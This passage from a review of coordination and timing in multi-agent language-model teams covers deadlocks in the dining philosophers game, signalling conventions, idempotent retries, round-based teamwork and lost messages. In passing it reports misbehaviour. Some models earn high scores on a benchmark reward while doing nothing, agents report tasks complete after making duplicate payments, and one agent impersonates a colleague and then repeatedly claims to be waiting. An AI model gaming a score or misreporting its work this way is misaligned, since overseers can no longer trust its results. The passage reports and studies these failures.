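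Slow responses can be especially harmful in teamwork. *ROAR* (2026) compared models in a multiplayer shooting game with and without real-time constraints. The constraints lowered every model's score on the cooperative level, and scores fell more there than on the other three levels. However, in *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an agent that decides when to speak as well as what to say. It performed about as well as the human players in online games of Mafia, a social deduction game.

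*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of live agents on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which two players defuse a bomb before its timer runs out. One agent could see the bomb, the other had the instructions, and they could message each other. None of the models tested defused a bomb in real time, while nine out of ten human pairs could defuse an entry-level one.

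Parekh and colleagues then paused the timer while the agents were thinking and moved it forward 3 seconds each time the agent handling the bomb took a turn. The models still struggled, even when the bomb had only one puzzle. They misread images, lost track of what had already happened and rarely recovered from mistakes, so faster responses alone would not have been enough for these pairs to succeed.

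## Experiments in which agents choose at the same moment

Players of *The Mind* choose when to act. In many other experiments, the software sets the time, and each agent chooses without seeing the others' choices. The agents don't need to agree on a time, but their choices still have to be compatible.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, nobody ever eats, a situation computer scientists call a deadlock.

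In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to language models, with copies of one model playing all the philosophers. At each turn, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks automatically eats and then puts the forks down. The standard prompt tells the agents to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals and share them fairly.

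In simultaneous mode, all five choose before seeing what the others do at that step. In sequential mode, they act one at a time, and each sees the result of the previous action. The table shows how often each model deadlocked without messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Agent | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
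| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

The intervals are wide because each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than agents choosing at random, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps that of the random agents. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok averaged about 13 meals in a 30-step episode, compared with 9 for the random agents and 4 for Gemini.

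Taking turns solved the deadlock problem for most agents but not for Claude. In its deadlocked sequential episodes, Claude chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Claude's philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks that others held, and none put a fork down before time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these standoffs as deadlocks. Grok showed a milder version of this pattern.

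Some philosophers can go without eating even when the deadlock rate is zero. In Gemini's sequential episodes, the five philosophers together averaged fewer than two meals per episode, partly because only one of them acted at each step.

### Changing the rules around one model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous mode and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Deadlock rate | 95% interval |
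|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6 |
| Prompt that leaves out the goal | 100.0% | 83.9–100.0 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 |
| Prompt with a fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1 |
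| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6 |

Three rounds of messages made a large difference, but one round made no clear difference. With five rounds, the agents deadlocked in one of 20 episodes, which is not evidence that five rounds are worse than three. Letting the agents remember the last few steps did not clearly help.

The fixed rule tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both reach for the fork between them. One gets it and the other waits without a fork, so the five can never hold one fork each. This rule produced 22 meals per episode, the most of any condition with five philosophers. The prompt to sometimes wait also prevented deadlock, but it produced only about 8 meals.

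The prompt to predict the neighbours' choices also included a suggestion to wait if everyone was likely to grab a fork at the same time, so some of its effect may come from that suggestion rather than from reasoning about the neighbours.

The effect of group size is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a larger table has many more arrangements of forks, so a random sequence of moves is less likely to reach the deadlocked one. But Gemini's moves were far from random. Suppose deadlock happens when all the philosophers make the same first move, and each has the same small, independent chance of doing something else. If five philosophers all make the same move 90% of the time, ten would do so 81% of the time, not 10%. The prompts state how many philosophers there are, so perhaps Gemini chose differently at the larger table.

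Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around a model, not its capability, determine whether it coordinates. Their results show that the rules can matter a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they tested the extra message rounds and alternative prompts only on that model, and the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under identical rules.

### Why knowing what everyone said is not enough

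In the one-round condition, as the paper describes it, every philosopher broadcasts a message, the software adds all the messages to every prompt, and then everyone acts. If this happens in every run, the messages are common knowledge before the philosophers act. Yet Gemini deadlocked in 26 of 30 episodes.

Agents can have common knowledge of each other's messages and still not have agreed on a plan. Suppose all five philosophers announce that they will take the left fork. They now have common knowledge that they are heading for a deadlock, but not of which of them should change course. If all five switch to the right fork, they deadlock again.

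More messages can't solve this for agents that are exactly alike. Suppose the five philosophers run the same deterministic program and receive the same prompt. At the start, each sees a free fork on either side, so they all send the same message and make the same move. Each then sees the same thing as the others, so their messages and moves match at every later step. If one philosopher ever held two forks, all five would, which would take ten forks. There are only five, so nobody ever eats.

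Something has to make the philosophers different, such as a number (as in the fixed rule), a turn order or a random draw. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the prompts also give each philosopher a different name. Over several rounds, small differences in the messages can develop into different plans. In the three-round condition, Gemini's philosophers did what they had announced 76% of the time.

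The one-round result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the messages arrived too late to affect the current step. The prompts printed in the paper do not match its description, and in the one-round condition they seem to have each philosopher send a message and choose an action in the same reply. They also show each philosopher only the messages from its two neighbours. If the printed prompts are accurate, the messages were not common knowledge among all five philosophers in the three-round condition either, yet deadlock still disappeared.

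Whichever description is right, the experiment does not test the theorem that simultaneous action requires common knowledge. That theorem is about agents who must respond at the same moment to an unpredictable trigger. This game has no trigger, and the software makes everyone act at the same moment. The philosophers succeed by acting differently from one another, which they can do without messages if they follow the fixed rule.

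Private random draws could stop two writers from pausing together when they need to, but draws that differ help philosophers who must not all do the same thing.

### High scores without meals

A team can also avoid deadlock by achieving nothing. In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) scored newer models with a reward that combines several measures. In this version, the philosophers take turns in a shuffled order for five rounds, and eating is a separate action. The reward for an episode is

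*1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × (meals per turn) − 0.3 × (variance in meals) − 0.1 × (share of actions spent thinking).*

"No deadlock" is 1 if the philosophers avoid deadlock and 0 if they don't. These are some of the averages with five philosophers:

| Model | Reward | Deadlock rate | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10.0% | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10.0% | 0.076 |
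| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 16.7% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30.0% | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53.3% | 0.057 |

Mistral-Small's philosophers never ate, but they scored almost as well as Grok's. They earned 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 83.3% of episodes and lost only 0.006 for thinking. They lost nothing for unequal meals, because each philosopher had zero meals. With ten or fifteen philosophers, Mistral-Small had the highest reward.

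Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ate no meals but earned the full 1.0 for avoiding deadlock, because the software could not read any of its answers as actions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward. Its average fell from 0.020 meals per turn to 0.008, although in only a single training run.

A team that never acts also satisfies the definition of an ordered joint response, so anyone who tests a team on such a task has to measure whether it acts at all, as well as whether it ever acts wrongly.

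### When copies match too well

The philosophers' problem also occurs in road traffic. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage, where each kept trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but not with another car that follows the same policy.

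Several studies have found that copies of a language model do well when they should make the same choice and badly when they should make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested this in simple two-player games. Copies tended to choose the same action in games that reward matching. In games where the players must take different actions, they often still chose the same one, and several models scored well below the benchmark. Knowing that the partner is a copy does not help in these games, because it doesn't determine which player should take which action.

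With more agents, the same tendency can overload a shared resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a game in which each agent decides whether to use a resource with limited capacity. Suppose ten agents share a resource that has room for five. If each flips a coin to decide, more than five will try to use it about 38% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. If all ten reason alike from the same history, either all will try to use it or none will. The paper therefore treats unpredictability as a safety mechanism.

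*Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this problem the "symmetry trap" and says the usual remedies solve only part of it. Asking agents to predict one another helps them divide up targets, but it also makes them choose different targets when they should choose the same one. This fits *DPBench*, where prompting agents to predict their neighbours' choices nearly eliminated deadlock. *Theory of Scene* instead has agents reason from the scene they share, and this method worked in all three of its test environments.

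### Matching by focal points

People who can't communicate often match each other's choices by picking whatever stands out. When people are asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares models with people from Amsterdam and Nottingham on 28 multiple-choice questions. In the "pick" version, players choose any option. In the "coordinate" version, they score only if they choose the same option as a partner. The measure is how often two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would give a value of 1, and the maximum with five options is 5.

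| Players | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from one family did about as well as people or better when trying to match. But the models matched almost as often when they had no reason to. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 and 0.98, but raised the models' scores by at most 0.29. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from similar habits rather than from reasoning about a partner.

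These habits are less useful with an unfamiliar partner. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, and a mixed group of models did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions. Asked to choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. The models did much better when told to choose as someone from the relevant city would. With that instruction, nearly all of them chose Saturday night on a question about times of the week, as most people did when trying to match each other.

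### A signal with no agreed meaning

Focal points help when both players face the same options and neither has private information. Hayler and colleagues also tested what happens when one player has to tell the other about something only it can see. In their game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can do one of four things:

- end the game, for a joint reward of 1
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5
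- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free.

Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. The reward is 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining.

If Alice and Bob have agreed that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, "on" could just as well mean dog. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If Bob guesses, using the light earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, while removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. The light is better only if p is above 75%.

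Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that any meaning was arbitrary but settled on "on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was dog. Some models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games.

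Telling a model that its partner was a copy made things worse. When told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned on the light the rest of the time. It acted as if the two copies shared a convention, but they did not.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that play both roles. The average scores show how far a convention reaches:

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Average score |
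|---|---|
| Both halves of one program | 9.75 |
| Two programs written separately by the same model | 2.41 |
| Two programs written by different models | −0.51 |

A single program almost always agrees with itself. Whether two programs written by the same model agree depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro's pairs scored a perfect 10 because the model chose the same meaning every time, while Claude Opus 4.5's pairs averaged −7.5. Each model had only three such pairs, so these figures are rough.

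The models did better after reading a short text that told them to avoid conventions that could just as well be reversed. In a test of four models, average scores without the text ranged from −1 to 7, depending on which model played which role. With it, all 16 pairings removed the wall and scored 5 in every game. The text can lower scores when a game lasts for several rounds, because players can then work out a convention as they go. In a ten-round version of the game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 without the text. With it, they took the safe option every time and averaged 50.

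More capable models are not reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 0% of the time at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### What shared training can supply

Shared training can give agents a convention before they interact. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, the first player signals one of two cards, 1 or 2, by choosing action A or C. Programs written by different models scored 9.53 out of 10 on average, because almost all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. Alphabetical and numerical order are so common in text that models from different companies learn to use them the same way.

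The same habit fails in the game with the light. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". The order can also depend on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes alphabetically before *Katze* (cat).

If training leads Alice and Bob to follow the same convention in every possible run, the convention is common knowledge from the start under the formal definitions, just as agents in an asynchronous system can have common knowledge of their programs' rules. But the animal behind the wall differs from run to run, and Bob's local state at the start is the same whether it is a cat or a dog. Bob therefore can't know from training which animal it is, and has to get that information from Alice during the game.

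Once the convention is established, signaling takes little effort. If "on" means cat, Bob can infer from the light being left off that the animal is a dog, just as a null message carries information.

The writers in the network with the fault are in the same position. If W1 and W2 are copies of one model, they might both have learned the rule "pause five steps after the time written in the warning" in training. They can't learn from training that a fault has occurred, so M still has to send the warning.

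### Conventions that agents learn in training

Agents can also learn conventions by reinforcement learning, practising a task many times and adjusting their behavior to earn more reward. They often practise with copies of themselves, which researchers call self-play. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that the resulting conventions can fail between agents trained separately. In their simplest game, two agents must pick the same card out of five. Agents that trained together always succeeded, because they had learned a rule such as "always pick green". Agents from separate training runs matched no more often than by chance, since those from another run might have learned to pick purple.

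An earlier method, other-play, prevents such rules by shuffling the colors and positions differently for each agent during training. But it gives the agents nothing to use instead, so they matched only by chance, even with the partner they trained with.

Benintendi and colleagues added a signal within each game. Each agent has an "attention map" of the parts of the image that most influence its decisions. At every step, it receives its partner's map from the step before. Training rewards the agents for attending to the same objects as their partner. Over seven steps, they narrow their attention to one card, and then each picks a card privately. Their picks matched 87.2% of the time with partners from the same training run and 82.3% with partners from other runs.

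An attention map that always arrives one step later is effectively a message with a fixed delay, although the researchers describe the method as coordination without explicit communication. When the shuffling was removed, the agents went back to conventions that only their own partner knew. They matched only by chance when either the maps or the training to focus on objects was removed.

The same study also included a cooking game in which only one agent can see the recipe. The other agent needs to know the recipe too, and can infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. Ordinary self-play agents scored 167.6 with their own partner but 104.2 with an unfamiliar one. Agents with attention maps scored 143.3 and 132.2, respectively. They lost some of the benefit of a private convention but worked better with unfamiliar partners.

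### What training in lockstep builds in

Most of these training environments run in lockstep. At each step, the software collects one action from every agent, updates the environment, and gives every agent a new observation. An agent's policy can depend on its whole history of observations and actions, so the agent can work out the current step from the length of that history. In effect, the agents have a global clock, and every observation arrives after an exact, known delay. Common knowledge is easiest to gain under these conditions.

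*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes how agents can choose a joint action without exchanging messages. If two agents can see each other and know how far the other can see, each can work out which area they both see. What happens in that area is common knowledge between them, so their policies can base the joint action on it. A shared source of random numbers lets them make the same random choice. The method works only if both agents see the area at the same step. If one agent's view is a step old, the two may start from different facts and choose incompatible actions.

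Suppose the writers trained in a simulator where M's warning always reached both of them one step after M sent it. They could learn to pause as soon as it arrived, and they would always pause together. In the network with the fault, the warning can take up to 3 steps to reach one writer and up to 5 to reach the other, so the same writers, with unchanged policies, could pause as much as 4 steps apart. They would lose their common knowledge because the real network allows runs that never occurred in training.

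As with R2 and D2, a fixed delay would be harmless, but if the delay varies, the writers need messages marked with their sending times, a shared clock and a known maximum delay. They also have to learn to wait until that maximum has passed, and training without delays gives them no reason to.

Actions that last different lengths of time cause another problem, because agents can no longer tell the time by counting their own decisions. Suppose both writers receive a warning at the same moment, but W1 is in the middle of a save that takes four more steps. W2 would have to wait, and would need to know when W1 will finish. Xiao, Tan and Amato similarly noted in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that synchronizing decisions means waiting for other agents to finish and communicating reliably about when they have. Their method lets each agent choose its next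 action as soon as its last one ends. This suits tasks in which agents can work at their own pace, but it does not by itself let two agents act at the same moment.

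## Evidence from working teams of language-model agents: which timing assumptions hold

The theorems about delivery deadlines assume a maximum delay for every message, a clock that all agents read identically, a protocol that everyone knows, complete memories and no failures. A language model provides none of these by itself, but the software around it can provide some, for example by keeping a log, running the agents in numbered rounds, or refusing one agent's edit while another is still writing. Whether a theorem applies to a team depends on the software as much as on the model.

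### Time-outs are not delivery limits

T1 can redirect at time 5 because M's warning to W2 takes at most 5 steps. Agents that call outside services usually have a time-out instead of such a bound. A time-out limits how long the sender waits for an answer but not how long the request can take, so a request that has timed out may still be in transit.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents built on nine models could make a change on a simulated service, such as charging a customer or publishing a post, exactly once. If the service had made the change and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost never repeated the request (0.5% of runs), because they checked first. If the request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the same models made the change twice in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it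 had completed the task.

Better reasoning cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out. In one run it never arrives, and in another it arrives much later. The agent cannot tell the two runs apart until the late request arrives. An agent that always completes the task in the first run must eventually resend the request. It therefore also resends it in the second run, where the original then arrives too.

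A known limit removes the problem, just as it does for T1: the agent waits until the limit has passed, then checks. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The experiment compared several waiting times, under a fixed delay of 90 seconds and under delays that varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours:

| Policy before repeating a request | Exactly once, fixed delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average time, varying delay |
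|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Label every request | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

In the last row, the agents used idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. An agent can then safely repeat a request without knowing what happened to the first one. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. Keys also help when the network delivers one request twice. The agent gets no error in that case, so it has no reason to check.

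Keys would let M safely resend its warning until W2 confirmed receipt. But T1 could not learn from the keys when W2 had paused, so it would still need a delivery limit or a confirmation.

Many client libraries make things worse by automatically repeating failed requests without telling the model. When Li imitated this behavior, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as safe to call repeatedly. An agent can use this hint to judge whether a retry is harmless, but not how long the first request might still take.

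### Rounds as a clock

Many teams run in rounds. The software sends every agent a prompt, waits for all the answers, and then starts the next round. The round number can serve as a shared clock. If every prompt always contains the same list of tasks, that list is common knowledge among the agents before they answer.

But agents that act in the same round may act at very different times. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured how long three models took per round on three sets of questions:

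| Questions | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Multiple choice in many subjects (MMLU) | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

If the software carried out each answer on arrival, two writers that paused "in the same round" could pause six minutes apart. To make them pause together, the software has to hold all the answers until the last one arrives, then carry them out simultaneously. Each round therefore takes as long as its slowest answer. A designer can't fix this by leaving out the slowest model, because different models are slowest in different rounds. On the school mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8%.

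Even with such a barrier, agents in the same round may have different information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran some of their agents in lockstep, but applied each agent's changes to a shared store as soon as it answered. A slower agent could therefore see what a faster one had written in the same round. To prevent this, the software would have to show every agent the store as it was when the round began.

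### Assigned work and self-organized work

Rounds and locks do not by themselves make a team efficient. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents three programming projects: a mathematics library, a sales-data analysis and a program for drawing graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In one version, most of the subtasks were independent. In the other two, half or most of them formed a chain in which each subtask depended on the one before. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

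In the first experiment, the software assigned the subtasks in advance. In the second, the agents chose their own and could message each other about it. These are the medians across all runs:

| Measure | Assigned | Self-organized |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

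A typical self-organized team was slower than a single agent. These teams also sent far more messages, and the number grew with team size. They had more idle rounds, in which an agent wrote messages but completed no work. In one run, an agent reported 13 times in a row that it was still blocked. The comparison may make self-organized teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that exceeded the round limit and left out those that never finished. All 91 repeats were for self-organized teams.

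Self-organized teams did have one advantage, in that other agents could take over unfinished subtasks when one agent was slow. This may explain the smaller gap in the last row.

Even with perfect coordination, the order of the subtasks limits how much a team can speed up the work. If 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents can finish at most 1/(0.1 + 0.9/5) ≈ 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, the limit is about 1.2 times.

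The software did much of the coordination in both experiments. At the start of each round, it showed every agent the status and owner of every subtask. It did not let an agent claim a subtask until the ones it depended on were marked as done, and a lock stopped two agents from writing to the same file at the same time. When the software assigned the work itself, it gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. That agent could see from its own history when the previous step was complete, so it did not need to know anything about its teammates.

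Self-organized agents still edited the same files, replaced teammates' work from earlier rounds and tried to start subtasks too early. In the first round of one run, all three agents saw the same list of subtasks and, like the identical philosophers, made the same choice. They all claimed a function for rounding numbers, but one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

A lock cannot prevent all of these conflicts. It makes the second agent wait, but that agent may then replace the file without having read the first agent's version. The software would also have to reject any edit based on an old version.

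### When agents do not follow a fixed program

T1's plan relies on W2 pausing whenever it receives a warning. If W2 sometimes decides not to pause, T1 cannot know that W2 has paused, even if every message arrives on time.

Li's experiment gives a rough measure of how consistent language-model agents are. When the same model faced the same situation twice, its first action after a time-out was of the same kind in 82% of cases. Agreement was just as high (87%) between situations that differed only in whether the service had made the change, which the agents could not detect. The hidden difference did not affect their behavior, as the definition of knowledge would lead us to expect.

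Agents may also change answers they have already shared with their teammates. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematics question. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. If the software had stopped after the first round, it would have accepted a majority answer that was wrong and about to change. How often agents change their answers depends on the model. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer to 64 of 100 multiple-choice questions after seeing other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one.

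Ruan and colleagues therefore designed a protocol, Aegean, that waits until enough agents have agreed for a set number of rounds, then cancels any answers still in progress. This made teams 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5%. Stopping early works because the team needs only one good answer. The two writers could not use this shortcut, because both have to pause.

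The protocol's guarantees assume that when an agent sees better reasoning, it will improve its own answer to match. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, exchanging answers never lowered a model's accuracy, and it raised Llama's from 43% to 79% on the multiple-choice questions. But discussion can introduce errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that many of the problems emerged after the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents in a correct minority sometimes adopted the wrong majority's answer. Since all these runs failed, they don't show how often discussion helps.

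An agent's promise to act is therefore weak evidence that it will. T1 is safer relying on a confirmation that the software generates after it has paused W2. Similarly, once the software has recorded a team's decision as final, it no longer matters if an agent changes its mind.

The format of a message is also part of the protocol. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects problems developers have reported, including agents that sometimes send their teammates malformed messages. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before its command. The software rejected 309 of these replies, although a more tolerant program could have read 308 of them. The route to a model can also matter. When the researchers sent 50 requests directly to OpenAI, GPT-5.4-mini gave a single command each time. When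 they sent the same requests through an intermediary, 7 replies contained several commands, which the software could not read.

### When agents forget or ignore what they have received

If W1's context loses the warning and the record of its pause, the writers lose their common knowledge of the fault. The switchers then can't have the nested common knowledge they need, even if their own memories are perfect.

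*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 records of agent teams. In 2.8% of the records, agents went back to an earlier state of the work after losing part of their conversation history. Restoring an agent from a saved copy can have a similar effect. The agent may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). A log outside the model can prevent this, but only if the software shows the log to the agent or checks it before carrying out the action.

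A complete memory helps an agent only if the agent uses it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. No person checked the language model's labels, so these counts rest on its judgment.

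An agent can know something in the formal sense without using it, so the proofs that agents *need* certain knowledge still hold for inattentive agents. But the programs that make this knowledge *sufficient* only work if each agent acts on it, and these agents often didn't.

Waiting can fail for the same reason. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Alex had never received the question, so the agent could infer nothing about Alex from the lack of a reply.

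### Lost, late and incomplete messages

Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between agents. The paper reports more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web administration, online shopping and software repair. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 21% gave no immediate signal. One arrangement of agents coped with faulty messages far better than two others.

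How often a failure stayed silent depended on the fault:

| Fault | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence for the final decision never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

Missing messages were easy to notice because the next agent was waiting for them. Incomplete messages caused more hidden failures because the next agent could still read them and continue. The theorems about delivery deadlines do not cover incomplete messages, since they assume that a message arrives as its sender wrote it. The report on developers' problems attributes only 2.6% of those problems to communication between agents, but developers can report only the problems they notice.

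An agent can also infer little from a time-out about its cause. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, time-outs followed lost data, variable delays, and broken or stalled connections. The same fixed delay sometimes produced a late message and sometimes a time-out.

The three arrangements differed in how evidence reached the agent that made the final decision. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which reported to the decision agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor received the evidence, verified it and made the decision. The flat arrangement added a second channel to the sequential one, which carried the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. In runs with faults, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while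 switching to another model rescued less than 5%.

The second channel carries the worker's evidence but not the verifier's approval. If the decision agent must not act before the verifier has approved, it still needs a message chain through the verifier or, if there are firm deadlines, a centipede that includes the verifier.

The timing of the loss also mattered. In some of the web administration tasks, the worker read several pages in turn. When the researchers blocked the result of one of these reads, 82 of 110 runs received a later one, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs that received no later result all failed. When the researchers instead blocked the final handover of evidence, the worker had already stopped reading pages, and all the matched runs failed.

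These success rates do not predict how often working teams fail, because the researchers introduced the faults on purpose. Some runs with the right final answer also counted as failures because evidence was missing.

Crashes can be hard to detect for a different reason. In the usual theory, a crashed agent goes silent. Ruan and colleagues assume this too, and also that messages eventually start to arrive within some time limit. They need some limit because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one agent may crash.

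The software that runs an agent may output an answer after the agent has crashed. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A teammate that received such an answer would wrongly conclude that the coordinator had finished.

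### Shared memory as a message channel

Agents can also pass information through a shared file or store. If W2 writes "paused" to a file and T1 reads it, the write and the read form a message chain from W2 to T1. Unlike an ordinary message, the information arrives only when T1 reads the file.

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested this with four agents that used the same model and did not know they had teammates. Each agent received a short arithmetic task and a store that the software presented as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation. In one case, the first agent had to find the digit sum of 861298 (34) and the second that of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

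Both GPT-6 Astra agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs when they shared a store, and in none when each had a private but otherwise identical store. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and found that both agents were right in 47 of 50 runs with the shared store and in none with private stores.

The result depended on an ordinary instruction in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. The agents always looked at the store first, when it was still empty. Almost all of them looked again after their partner had written its half if they had the instruction, but none did without it, and most of the agents without it never wrote down their own half either.

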